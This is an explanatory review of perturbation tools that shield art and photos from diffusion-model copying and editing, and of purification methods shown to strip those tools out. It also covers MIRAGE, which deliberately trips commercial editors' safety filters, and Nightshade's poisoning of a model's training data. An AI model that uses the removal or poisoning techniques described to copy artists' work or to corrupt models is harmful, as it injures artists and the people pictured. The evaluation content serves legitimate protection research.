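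$\Omega(x,T)$ is the copy of $x$ in target style $T$, and $\Phi$ is the feature extractor. The second term is zero while the LPIPS estimate of the visible difference is below the limit $p$, and grows above that limit at a rate set by $\alpha$. The portrait and its copy differ mainly in style, so moving the portrait towards the copy changes mainly its style features.

A cloak that shifts the portrait only partway towards another style can still work, because a generator's output changes gradually, unlike a face recogniser's answer. The generator can then produce an awkward blend, such as a realist portrait with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes.

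In 2023 Shan and colleagues reported that 93% of artists rated the protection successful. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on cloaked works by four living artists and by historical painters, then showed 1,156 participants four imitations beside four originals and asked how well the protection had worked. Fewer than 5% of ratings were favourable when the works were not cloaked. In a follow-up on harder cases with 151 of the artists, 87% called the protection successful when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, and about 92% did when the test used scenario.gg, a commercial service whose model the team could not inspect.

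These ratings probably overstate how much cloaking helps a working artist. Participants counted an imitation as a failure if it was in the wrong style or simply ugly, but a copier can throw away ugly results and try again. Artists are also stricter judges than most buyers. Several told the team that they could spot flaws in imitations of uncloaked work but doubted that the general public would.

The rating for historical painters was 93%, but the project's website now warns that Glaze is "less or not effective" for styles already trained into base models, such as Van Gogh's. The discrepancy is probably because the study tested only copiers who fine-tuned a model, while someone who wants a Van Gogh can ask the base model for one.

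The study also tested the original program. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists the current version as 2.2, which adds support for newer Nvidia graphics cards. Version 2.1 contained the patch against Hönig and colleagues' attack.

### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Two other tools from 2023 show how much depends on the copier's method. Liang and Wu built Mist to protect paintings. It is best known for attacking the encoder, but by default it attacks the encoder and the denoiser together. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) aims to protect people from DreamBooth, a popular fine-tuning method that teaches a generator to depict a particular person from a handful of photos.

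| | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures it protects | Paintings | Photos of a person's face |
| Point of attack | The encoder, the denoiser or (by default) both | The denoiser, during fine-tuning |
| What the perturbation does | Moves the latent towards a repeating pattern of the word "MIST"; by default, also raises the training error | Raises the training error |
| Original test with DreamBooth | Van Gogh paintings, 50 generated images per setting | Four photos each of 50 people |
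| Result | Generated images that resembled the originals fell from 88% to 26% with the encoder attack alone, and to 10% by default | Generated images without a detectable face rose from 7% to 63% |
| Weakness in the same tests | After cropping and resizing, 58% resembled the originals with the encoder attack and 72% by default | With two of the four photos unprotected, only 29% lacked a face |

Liang and Wu also tested Mist against textual inversion, a lighter method that learns a new "word" for the style without changing the model's weights. The denoiser attack cut the share of resembling images from 90% to 2%. Against DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser, the share was still 38%, and it rose to 96% after cropping and resizing, which left no protection. The encoder attack held up better, presumably because DreamBooth doesn't change the encoder. Artists can't know which method a copier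 will use, which is a good reason to combine the attacks, although the combination did worse than the encoder attack alone on cropped pictures. These results come from one painter's work and an automatic measure of resemblance.

Anti-DreamBooth accounts for the changing denoiser by simulating the abuser's fine-tuning. It briefly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on clean photos and uses that copy to compute a perturbation. It then fine-tunes the main model on the perturbed photos and repeats the process from there. After several rounds, the perturbation is fitted to a model that has already learned from protected photos, as the abuser's model will have.

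Le and colleagues had 40 people judge six generated images of each person. On average, 4.7 of the six were of good quality and 3.7 showed the right person without protection, compared with 0.4 and 1.2 with it. The tool did less well on a second set of photos, which showed celebrities. There, the share of images without a detectable face rose only from 10% to 31%. Steering the perturbation towards a chosen picture, as Mist and Glaze do, hardly worked. The number of clean photos mattered as much as it does for face recognition. When three of the four photos were unprotected, the results were almost the same as with no protection.

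### Photos that someone wants to edit

To stop AI editing of personal photos, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, built PhotoGuard in two variants. The simpler one is the encoder attack above, with a grey image as its target. The other attacks the entire editing process $F$, from encoding to finished picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|F(x+\delta)-x_T\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

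In their example, they asked Stable Diffusion to edit a photo of two men watching tennis so that the men appeared at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the model still put the men in wedding suits, but the picture had visible flaws. After the full attack, the suits did not appear, because the perturbation had also cancelled the effect of the request. The full attack takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to be traced back through every denoising step. Doing this required more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on the team's largest graphics card, so they traced it through only a few steps.

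Salman and colleagues compared edits of protected and unprotected photos across 60 edits, using a similarity score that gives identical pictures a 1. The score was 0.75 with random noise of the same strength, 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the full attack. The protection did change the edits, but the test favoured it because the team searched for a random starting point that gave a realistic edit of the original photo, then reused it for the protected one. A real abuser would search for a starting point that worked on the protected photo.

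One proposal for protecting images against future models is for AI companies to offer a protection service and train each new model to fail on pictures that already carry the company's perturbation. This would remove the second-mover advantage, because the company training the later model would be helping to protect the image's owner. It wouldn't help against companies that refuse to take part, or against anyone who keeps using an older open model that the perturbation never affected.

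Protection against editing is older than diffusion models. Le and colleagues describe UnGANable as a tool against editing with StyleGAN, an earlier generator that produces a face from a list of numbers. To edit a real photo, an abuser first has to find the list that reproduces it, a step called inversion. UnGANable's perturbation disrupts this step, so it protects only against editing tools that need inversion.

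### Whether the perturbations disrupt editing at all

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) tested PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that edits of protected pictures often matched the editor's request better than edits of unprotected ones. The PhotoGuard test used Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photos. A language model rewrote each caption into one similar request and one very different one. For a photo of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the similar request was a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the different one was two cats on a couch. The researchers edited each photo with and without protection, from five random starting points, and scored how well the results matched the request with two automatic metrics.

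Depending on the score and the kind of request, edits of 54% to 68% of the protected photos matched the request at least as well as edits of the unprotected ones. When the request was to repaint a photo in a style such as Cubism, the figure was 68% to 78%. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, it was 54% to 57%. Adding random noise instead of PhotoGuard's perturbation also improved the average match. Tang and colleagues argue that a diffusion model replaces whatever looks like noise with new content that fits the request, so it can change a noisier picture more freely.

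The figures for Mist and Glaze are close to the 50% expected if the cloaks made no difference, so they are better evidence that the cloaks failed to disrupt editing than that they helped the editor. Glaze's makers also designed it to counter fine-tuning, which this study didn't test. The result for PhotoGuard is more damaging, and it conflicts with the finding by Salman and colleagues that their full attack made edits match the request less. Tang and colleagues used far more photos and didn't select favourable starting points, so their result deserves more weight.

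But an edit that matches the request more closely doesn't necessarily do more harm to the person in the photo. If the girl's protected photo produces better cats because less of the girl is left, her parents have no reason to object. Tang and colleagues say that the edits still shared content with the originals, but their two scores don't measure this. Asking people whether they still recognise the subject would be a better test.

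### Commercial editors

By 2026 many people edited photos with commercial services whose models outsiders can't inspect. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used an open editing model to compute PhotoGuard's perturbations and two newer kinds, then tested the altered photos on OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The perturbations spoiled edits on the open model, but the commercial editors produced high-quality pictures from the same files.

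MIRAGE triggers the editing service's safety filter instead of disrupting the image generator. The perturbation moves a photo's features, as computed by a set of public models, towards those of forbidden material such as sexual images, in the hope that the company's private filter will react in the same way. If it does, the service refuses to edit the photo, whatever the request. In tests on 148 pictures in June 2026, more than 88% of editing attempts failed on each of the three services tested.

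This is the best published result against commercial editors, but it depends on a filter that each company can adjust at any time without telling anyone. Nasery and colleagues think companies will tolerate false alarms because they fear lawsuits. Editing programs that run on a home computer needn't have a filter, so the method can't stop an abuser who will accept a somewhat worse editor. It also inconveniences the owner, because the services will refuse even harmless edits of the posted copy.

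### From photos to video

The first protections against video generators that animate a single photo mostly made the video flicker, blur or freeze, but a poor video of a recognisable person can still humiliate that person. In *I2V-DETACH*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried instead to make the video show someone or something else.

Their method targets attention, the mechanism through which each part of the video under construction draws information from other parts and from the original photo. A score measures how strongly one part draws on another. The perturbation solves

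$$\min_{\delta}\;\big(\bar{S}_{\text{video}\to\text{photo}}-\bar{S}_{\text{video}\to\text{video}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon ,$$

where the first term is the average score between the video and the photo and the second is the average score within the video. The frames then depend more on one another and less on the photo. On an open model called CogVideoX, the result was often a clean video that fitted the request but showed a different person. Tang and colleagues' scores would count that as a failure of the protection, although it is what the person in the photo would want.

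Lee and colleagues measured how closely the video frames resembled the photo, with 100 as a perfect match. Across 100 pictures on CogVideoX, the average was 89.2 without protection, 78.4 with the best earlier method and 65.5 with their method, I2V-DETACH. Twenty people also rated how faithfully the videos preserved the photo, from 1 to 5. I2V-DETACH scored 1.5, and the four earlier methods scored between 3.3 and 4.3.

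The effect was much smaller on models that the team had not used to compute the perturbation. On Luma Ray 3.2, a commercial service, resemblance fell from 83.6 to 78.6, while the next-best method lowered it to 79.5. On Wan 2.1, a large open model, it fell from 92.4 to 83.3, while the next-best method lowered it to 85.4. These tests used only 30 pictures, so the gap of less than one point between the two methods on Luma could easily be chance. Even the five-point drop on Luma may not mean much, because an earlier method had lowered resemblance by about six points on CogVideoX and people still gave its videos 4.1 out of 5 for preserving the photo.

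With some protected photos, only the background or overall tone of the video changed. Protecting each picture also took about ten minutes and 62 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics card, hardware that most people who post photos of themselves can't access.

### Strength and visible damage

All these tools have a setting for how much the picture may change. A higher setting usually protects better because larger changes to pixel values can move the picture further in feature space, but those changes are also easier to see. Le and colleagues measured both effects for Anti-DreamBooth.

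| Strength limit | Visible difference (LPIPS) | Generated images without a detectable face | Similarity to the real person's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 (default) | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.15 |

The weakest setting was nearly invisible but gave almost no protection. Most of the benefit came between 0.01 and 0.05, and above that range image quality fell faster than protection improved. Returns also diminished for I2V-DETACH, where doubling the strength from the lowest setting lowered resemblance by 12 points and doubling it again lowered it by only 4 more.

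Glaze's makers had even less reason to raise the limit. Ratings of its protection rose from 93% to 96% as they raised $p$ from 0.05 to 0.2, while the share of artists willing to post the result fell from over 92% to about a third. At 0.2 the changes are plainly visible. Anti-DreamBooth's default has about the same LPIPS value, so if the two teams computed it the same way, its users have to accept damage to their photos that most artists refused for their paintings. Websites usually compress uploaded pictures, which is another reason to allow larger changes. According to *DCT-Shield*, larger pixel changes help a perturbation survive JPEG compression but leave the picture noisier.

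A perturbation's visibility also depends on the artwork. Suppose every pixel in a cartoon sky has a brightness of 200. Raising some pixels by 5 and lowering their neighbours by 5 creates differences of 10, and the sky looks blotchy. In an oil painting where neighbouring pixels already differ by 40, the same changes turn those differences into 30 or 50, which is hard to notice. The Glaze website says that Glaze's changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, but that version 2.0 improved this a great deal.

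Cartoonists and anime artists therefore have to choose between a weaker cloak and a more visible one, while a painter with heavy brushwork may get a strong cloak with little visible change. Cloaks are also easier to remove from flat art. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) note in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that the perturbation is easier to separate from the picture when there is little texture to hide it.

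## Whether the protection can be removed from images

Someone who downloads a protected picture can remove the perturbation before using it, and several teams have shown that ordinary software does this well. Most of these methods, known as purification, work by regeneration: a model that has learned what clean pictures look like redraws the protected one, losing the perturbation along with some other details.

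### How redrawing a picture removes the perturbation

DiffPure, the best-known removal method, began as a way to defend image classifiers against attack. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) explains why it also works against cloaks. DiffPure first adds random noise to the picture. A diffusion model trained on ordinary images then removes both the noise and the perturbation.

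The mathematics of denoising shows why. If $x$ is the original picture, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\eta$ the added noise, the model receives $v=x+\delta+\eta$. A model trained to make the smallest average squared error learns to return roughly

$$D(v)\approx\mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X+\eta=v\,],$$

which is the average of all the clean pictures $X$ that noise alone could have turned into $v$. Nothing in the formula allows for a perturbation, so the model treats it as noise unless it resembles something that clean pictures often contain.

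Suppose every pixel in a cartoon sky has a brightness of 200, and a cloak alternately adds and subtracts 5. After the program adds noise that typically shifts a pixel by 25, one pixel might have a brightness of 228. That could be 200 plus 5 of cloak and 23 of noise, or 200 plus 28 of noise. The training pictures included many plain skies and hardly any with this pattern, so the model produces a plain sky. Equally faint canvas grain would probably disappear too, and adding stronger noise removes more of both the cloak and the grain.

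Protectors can't easily avoid this, because a cloak has to consist of changes that people barely notice.

### Imitations made from purified art

Hönig and colleagues tested whether a model can still learn an artist's style from purified work. They protected 18 works by each of five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Each model generated pictures for 10 requests, such as a shoe or an astronaut riding a horse. The researchers paired each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five online workers judged which picture in each pair was of higher quality, and five in a separate study judged which better fitted the artist's style. The score is the share of judgments that favoured the picture from the model trained on protected work, so 50% means that the protection had achieved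 nothing and a score near 0% means that it had worked.

Noisy Upscaling was the best of the four removal methods tested. It adds noise to the picture, then runs it through an upscaler, a program that enlarges images and fills in detail. The upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, so it also removes noise. The makers of Glaze and Mist had reported that their cloaks survive upscaling. But Glaze's test compressed the picture first instead of adding noise, and the upscaler magnified the marks left by compression.

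The table gives the average share of votes that went to the imitation from protected work, first for quality and then for style.

| Protection | Works used as downloaded | After Noisy Upscaling | Best of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 22% / 31% | 39% / 42% | 57% / 51% |
| Mist | 9% / 19% | 43% / 44% | 62% / 53% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 12% / 22% | 45% / 44% | 57% / 52% |

When Hönig and colleagues averaged the results for the two questions, Noisy Upscaling had a median score above 40% for every tool. It scored 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. In response to an earlier removal method, the Glaze team had argued that purification does little for artists whose work the model doesn't already know. These scores suggest that this argument no longer holds.

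Glaze protected art poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred about 30% of the imitations made from Glazed art to those made from unprotected art, but the figures in Glaze's original study imply a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software. The script that Glaze's makers used produced worse imitations even of unprotected art, perhaps because it ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper reports version 2.1.

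The last column of the table compares the best of four attempts to copy protected art, as judged by the raters, with a single attempt from unprotected art. If the four attempts were independent and each was as good as an imitation from unprotected art, the best should have won more than 70% of the votes by luck alone, but it won 51% to 62%. The attempts were probably not independent, since they used the same works and requests, so the true benchmark is lower. Even so, the figures suggest that the cloaks still made copying somewhat harder. This is of little help to artists, because a real copier can also make four attempts.

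The results varied widely between artists. After Noisy Upscaling of Glazed pictures, imitations of one contemporary artist won 12% of the votes on quality, and imitations of another won 54%. Each score rests on only 50 votes, so it could easily be off by ten points, but not by forty. Removal worked worst for artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. Much of their apparent protection may therefore come from the model's weakness and would disappear with a better model.

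### What purification does to brushwork

The Glaze team replied that removing the cloak also damages the image. A note on the Glaze website compares Noisy Upscaling to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill in the holes. The filled-in patches contain neither the cloak nor the artist's own pixels. On this account, a copier who removes more of the cloak also loses more of the style, especially in textured work, faces and high-contrast pictures. Flat, smooth art loses little when the cloak is removed, so it is less protected.

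This follows from how denoising works, and the canvas grain in the earlier example is one case. Hönig and colleagues' scores support it only partly. Against Glaze, imitations made from purified works by Alphonse Mucha, whose posters have large areas of flat colour, won 56% on quality, while those made from Albrecht Dürer's dense, fine lines won 26%. But imitations of Edward Hopper, who painted smooth walls and skies, won 56% against Glaze and only 34% and 38% against the other two tools. The texture of his paintings can't explain that difference.

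If purification removed style in particular, imitations should also score worse on style than on quality, but they scored about the same on both. However, raters without art training might not notice that brushwork was lost, and many of the people who would otherwise have hired the artist might not notice either.

The team first tested its own version of the attack. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added new examples and acknowledged that the original code produced better pictures. Glaze 2.1 includes changes against Noisy Upscaling, described in the note as short-term tweaks, and the team says this version protects better than earlier ones. The note's evidence is a handful of sample images, which show that the patch helps with some pictures but not how often it helps.

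### Learning what a tool adds

LightShed avoids the loss of texture because it doesn't redraw the picture. Foerster and colleagues trained it on pairs consisting of an unprotected picture and the same picture after a public protection tool had been run on it. The difference between the two is the perturbation.

Martin and colleagues describe the rest of the method. A neural network learns to ignore what a picture shows and output only an estimate $\hat\delta$ of what the tool added. For a clean picture this should be nearly blank. The program measures the estimate's entropy, a number that is low for a blank or repetitive pattern and higher for a varied one, and flags the picture as protected if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts the estimate:

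$$x_{\text{clean}}=\tilde{x}-\hat{\delta}.$$

If the estimate of the perturbation is accurate, removing it preserves the artist's brushwork. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. They also report that it removed the perturbations effectively and that a single trained network could recognise the output of different tools.

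Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade both add patterns that follow the picture's outlines and textures instead of spreading out like random noise, and that a detector can learn this regularity. Running one tool after the other, as the illustrator Mignon Zakuga does, made the protected pictures easier to detect.

If developers change the pattern their protection tool adds to images, a trained LightShed network can become out of date, and the attacker then has to collect new pairs of clean and protected images. This gives developers a reason to keep updating their tools.

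### Removal with ordinary image editors

By 2026, people copying protected images no longer needed a special method to remove the protection. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* used general models that produce a new version of a picture from a short written request, in this case to clean up noise. The models had no information about the protection, and the newer, larger ones usually removed more of it than the older ones.

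The study's eight cases cover six schemes, which do not include Glaze. Four of the six are watermarks or hidden marks for tracing an image, which aren't designed to prevent anyone from using it. The evidence on protections against misuse comes from the other two, Mist and UnGANable, which blocks one way of manipulating face photos.

UnGANable prevented the manipulation software from reproducing the right face in any of the test pictures. After a general model cleaned the pictures, the software succeeded with 78% of them. Plain blurring, a technique older than any of these models, was enough for the software to succeed with 63%.

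For Mist, the researchers fine-tuned a generator on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings and used an automatic classifier to identify the style of its pictures. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three styles for 1.3% of the pictures with the cloak left in place, and for 74.6% after cleaning with a general model. The figure was 48.2% after cleaning with INSIGHT, a specialised method that relies on a photograph of each protected picture. However, Van Gogh was the classifier's first choice for only 4.1% of pictures even after the best cleaning. The main comparison has no score for a generator trained on the unprotected paintings, so it is hard to tell whether the imitations were still poor or the classifier was bad at identifying Van Gogh's style. Van Gogh is also an awkward test case because the base model can already imitate his style.

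The study also reports that LightShed failed to remove Mist. In this test, 15 people compared images from generators trained on small groups of cat pictures. They preferred the generator trained on unprotected pictures in more than 85% of comparisons with one trained on Mist pictures cleaned by LightShed. But they had no statistically significant preference between the generator trained on unprotected pictures and one trained on uncleaned Mist pictures. Mist may therefore have had little visible effect in this test, in which case LightShed had little to remove and may have damaged the pictures. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that LightShed's success with Nightshade carries over to every tool.

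### Purifying once for every editor

A perturbation that fails to transfer to another classifier has no effect there. Failing to transfer to an image generator is worse for the protector. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* points out that a generator the perturbation doesn't fool will redraw the picture without it. The copier can then edit the clean copy even in the software that the protection was designed to defeat.

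The researchers built a purifier called EditorClean by training a general image model to remove random noise from about 2,000 ordinary photos. It never saw a protected picture. They tested it on 2,100 editing tasks with portraits, animals and objects, using six protections that included PhotoGuard and Mist but again not Glaze. They measured how closely an edit of the protected picture matched the same edit of the original, in decibels:

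$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared difference}},$$

for pixel values between 0 and 1. Every 3 decibels halves the squared difference. Without purification, edits scored between 13.8 and 16.0 on the editor that the protections targeted. EditorClean raised this to between 17.5 and 19.4.

Even an unprotected picture scores only 19.6 decibels after going through EditorClean, because redrawing changes any picture a little. For four of the six protections, purified edits came within about a decibel of that score, so almost no protection was left. Mist and PhotoGuard remained about two decibels below it.

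In a smaller test, the researchers taught a model the styles of three artists from protected pictures and had a classifier judge whether the generated images were in the right genre. AdvDM and SDS are research methods that target the denoising process.

| Protection | No purification | JPEG compression only | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 9.0% | 66.0% | 99.7% |
| Mist | 0.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
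| PhotoGuard | 12.3% | 92.3% | 97.7% |
| SDS | 16.7% | 64.7% | 99.7% |
| None | 99.7% | 100% | 98.7% |

The compression results are the most worrying for users, because many websites compress uploads automatically, so a copier might defeat Mist without knowing it was there. But these protections were half as strong as in the editing tests, and getting the genre right is much easier than producing something a client would take for the artist's work. The copying method was also a light one that doesn't change the model's weights. The results are therefore better evidence of how fragile the perturbations are than of how convincing the imitations were.

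All these protections targeted old Stable Diffusion models, which might explain why they could be removed. To check, the researchers recomputed three of them against Step1X-Edit, a more recent editor with a different design. The protections did disrupt Step1X-Edit, but EditorClean, whose underlying model has the same general design as Step1X-Edit but was trained separately, again removed most of the effect. Updating the target model evidently isn't enough if the copier can purify the image with another model.

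EditorClean takes about a minute to purify a picture on a consumer graphics card. Someone copying one artist from 20 works would need about 20 minutes to clean them all. Cleaning a billion scraped pictures would take the same card about 1,900 years, so a company would want a detector like LightShed's to pick out the few that need it.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that a more robust image encoder neutralised Glaze, Mist, PhotoGuard and Nightshade without a separate step to remove the protection from the images. An AI developer could adopt such an encoder for other reasons and undo the protections as a side effect.

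### Protections built to survive removal

A protector can include the expected purification when computing the cloak, much as LowKey included face alignment. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* tried this with UnGANable. After each round of computation, the researchers ran the picture through a general model and started the next round from the result. The protection survived later cleaning in only 17% of the images.

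That percentage comes from 17 face photos, of which about three survived. The computation also stopped improving after four rounds, so the result may reflect a poor search method rather than a fundamental limit. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives some support for this, since it found that perturbations against image classifiers can survive purification when they are designed to, and that one computed against a single purifier also survives others in the same family. However, changing a classifier's single answer is easier than spoiling everything a generator might learn from a picture. The perturbations in those experiments were also made after the purifier was chosen, whereas an artist has to protect an image before knowing how someone will try to purify it.

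The strongest recent attempt at protection that resists removal is *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026). They trained a diffusion model to generate perturbations, and included compressed, resized or noisy pictures in the training. The model protects a picture in about a second, while one of the older methods they compared took nearly half an hour. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on protected face photos and scored how recognisable the person was in the generated images, with lower scores meaning better protection.

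| What happened to the photos first | Unprotected photos | Photos with the new protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Shrinking to half size | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Noisy Upscaling | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Planning for compression and resizing clearly helped, but neither this protection nor any other that Park and colleagues tested had any effect against Noisy Upscaling. They suggest including purifiers like this one in training too, which would be feasible because their model needs training only once. They leave open whether it would work.

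Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, got a more encouraging result with 300 artworks and six protection methods. With the strongest perturbations, which changed pixel values by up to 7% of their range, about half of the artworks still passed their test after Noisy Upscaling. Park and colleagues had allowed changes of only about 5%, which may explain some of the difference. But an artwork can pass the test even if a copier could use roughly half of the imitations. The others must miss the style or be badly distorted, by a cut-off that five raters set.

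Their more useful contribution may be a warning system. Artworks that are hard to protect with one method tend to be hard to protect with others, so a short trial run can predict how a picture will fare without fine-tuning a generator. The tool predicted that 40% to 57% of the artworks, depending on the measure of success, would fail after Noisy Upscaling whichever protection was used. About a third of the artworks it flagged passed anyway, compared with about 70% of the rest, so the warnings are informative but far from certain. An artist who received one could keep that picture offline. The trial run requires the artist, or a service acting for them, to guess which purifier a copier will use.

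### Whom and what the tests covered

Almost all of this evidence comes from small samples. Hönig and colleagues studied ten artists, fewer than they wanted. Their main results are for Glaze 1.1.1. They tested version 2.0 on only one artist, who draws in a cartoon style, which the Glaze team considers among the most vulnerable. Neither of the 2026 removal studies tested any version of Glaze. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that anyone can remove the current Glaze from any painting.

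The age of the generators matters less. The protections had been computed against those same generators or closely related ones, which favours the protector, and a copier can keep using an old generator. If anything, newer editors seem less affected. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* showed examples in which ChatGPT and Gemini edited protected pictures normally without any purification.

Lay judges probably rate removal as somewhat more successful than artists would. Hönig and colleagues report that the artists who looked at imitations of their own styles acknowledged that the methods worked, but there were too few of them for a statistical result. The people whose opinions affect an artist's income are mostly clients, and nobody in these studies asked art directors or publishers whether they would have bought the imitation.

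### The test a new protection would have to pass

*PREEMPT* (2026), a framework for testing image protections, distinguishes surviving ordinary sharing and editing from surviving deliberate removal. A new protection should have a score for each, so that an artist can judge whether the cloak will last through a website's compression and a fan's cropping, and whether it will stop someone willing to purify the image to copy the style.

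For deliberate removal, let $S_i(P,M)$ be how well a copier imitates artwork $i$ after purification $P$ with model $M$, as a share of what the same copier achieves with the unprotected picture. The protection works for that artwork only if

$$\max_{P,\,M}\;S_i(P,M)\le s,$$

where $s$ is the most imitation the artist will accept. The maximum is there because the copier chooses the purifier and the model and can keep the best result. Testers should report how many artworks meet this condition and which kinds fail.

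No one can test a protection against every purifier, but some should be in every test. *BlurGuard* (2025) presents a protection designed to resist removal and tests it against a good range of purifiers, including upscaling with and without noise and several versions of DiffPure. Testers should add a current general-purpose editor built differently from the model that the protection targets, and a remover trained on the protection's own output, as LightShed is. They should also put unprotected pictures through the same purifiers, because otherwise they can't tell the effects of a surviving cloak from damage done by the purifier.

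Protections need to be tested against simple tricks as well as sophisticated ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* tested a watermark called VINE, which uses broad, smooth changes instead of fine detail. After a general model redrew the pictures, a detector still found the watermark in 88% of them. But VINE's changes were concentrated near the edges, and after the researchers trimmed a narrow border, the detector found it in only 7%. The researchers think broad changes are a promising direction if they cover the whole picture. However, such changes would be easier to see in a cartoon sky.

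## Whether poisoned works can damage a model trained on them

A style cloak only has to spoil the fine-tuning of one person copying an artist's style, using a small set of works that are mostly cloaked. Nightshade targets companies that train a model on hundreds of millions of pictures, so its poisoned pictures have to affect the model despite a much larger number of ordinary ones.

### How a picture of a dog teaches a model to draw cats

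In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tested a crude poison, pictures of cats with captions about dogs. After training on 1,000 such pairs, image generators failed to draw what was requested more than 90% of the time. But a person can easily see that the captions are wrong, and an automatic check of captions against pictures caught 89% of the pairs.

Nightshade keeps the true caption and changes the picture's features instead. It starts with a real photo of a dog and asks an image generator for a typical photo of a cat. It then computes a perturbation that moves the dog photo towards the cat photo in feature space:

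$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|\Phi(x_{\text{dog}}+\delta)-\Phi(x_{\text{cat}})\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_{\text{dog}},\,x_{\text{dog}}+\delta)\le p .$$

People still see a dog, and the caption still says "dog", but the numbers the generator trains on are close to those for a picture of a cat. Each of these pictures strengthens the generator's link between the word "dog" and the features of cats. With enough of them in the training data, a request for a dog running in snow produces a cat in snow.

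Nightshade's formula is almost the same as Glaze's, except that Glaze moves a picture towards a copy of itself in another style. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze to poison a general model, they needed about 800 pictures, almost as many as when they used pictures with wrong captions. Nightshade needs fewer because its pictures all change the model in the same way. Ordinary dog photos differ in breed, pose, background and caption quality, so the changes they make to a model's weights partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade moves all its dog photos towards the same kind of typical cat. Artists who moved their dragon pictures towards many different subjects would presumably lose much of this advantage.

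### What the tests found

The study's final version, from 2024, covers four image generators that are now well out of date. The researchers trained a small one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also took three already trained models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) and trained each further on 100,000 new pictures, as companies do when they update a model. They attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles. An attack counted as successful when an automatic classifier labeled the generated picture as something other than the requested concept. With clean models, the classifier did this less than 8% of the time.

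About 50 poisoned pictures of a concept gave a success rate of 70% to 80%. On Stable Diffusion XL, 100 gave 85% and 200 gave 96%. The pictures that still passed the classifier were often poor, such as a dog with six legs. The perturbations also transferred fairly well between models. When the researchers made 200 poisoned pictures using one of the four models and trained another on them, the success rate was 72% to 90%.

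The poison also affects related words, so a company can't avoid the damage by changing "dog" to "puppy" in users' requests. The researchers measured this effect on Stable Diffusion XL, sorting other concepts by how close the model's text encoder placed them to the poisoned one.

| Closeness to the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
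| Very close | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Close | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Fairly distant | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Distant | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The rates in the last row are no higher than a clean model's ordinary error rate. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for dragons and for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, but not requests for Van Gogh's style.

Spoiling a whole model took far more poisoned pictures. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures became generally bad when the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each. By one common measure of image quality, it was then worse than a generator from 2017. Those 25,000 poisoned pictures were added to 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the update. The model trained from scratch reached a similar state with 500 poisoned concepts, or 50,000 pictures, which was nearly 5% of its training data. Both are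 very large shares for protesters to supply.

### Why the number depends on the clean pictures

Even a huge collection contains fairly few pictures of most things. Shan and colleagues examined LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, and found that the word "dog" appeared in about 0.1% of captions. More than 92% of the nouns they counted each appeared in less than 0.04% of captions. Poison aimed at one concept has to counteract the effect of only the clean pictures of that concept and closely related things.

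In the model they trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% success rate rose in a straight line with the number of clean ones. On average it was about 2% of them:

$$n_{\text{poison}}\approx 0.02\times n_{\text{clean}} .$$

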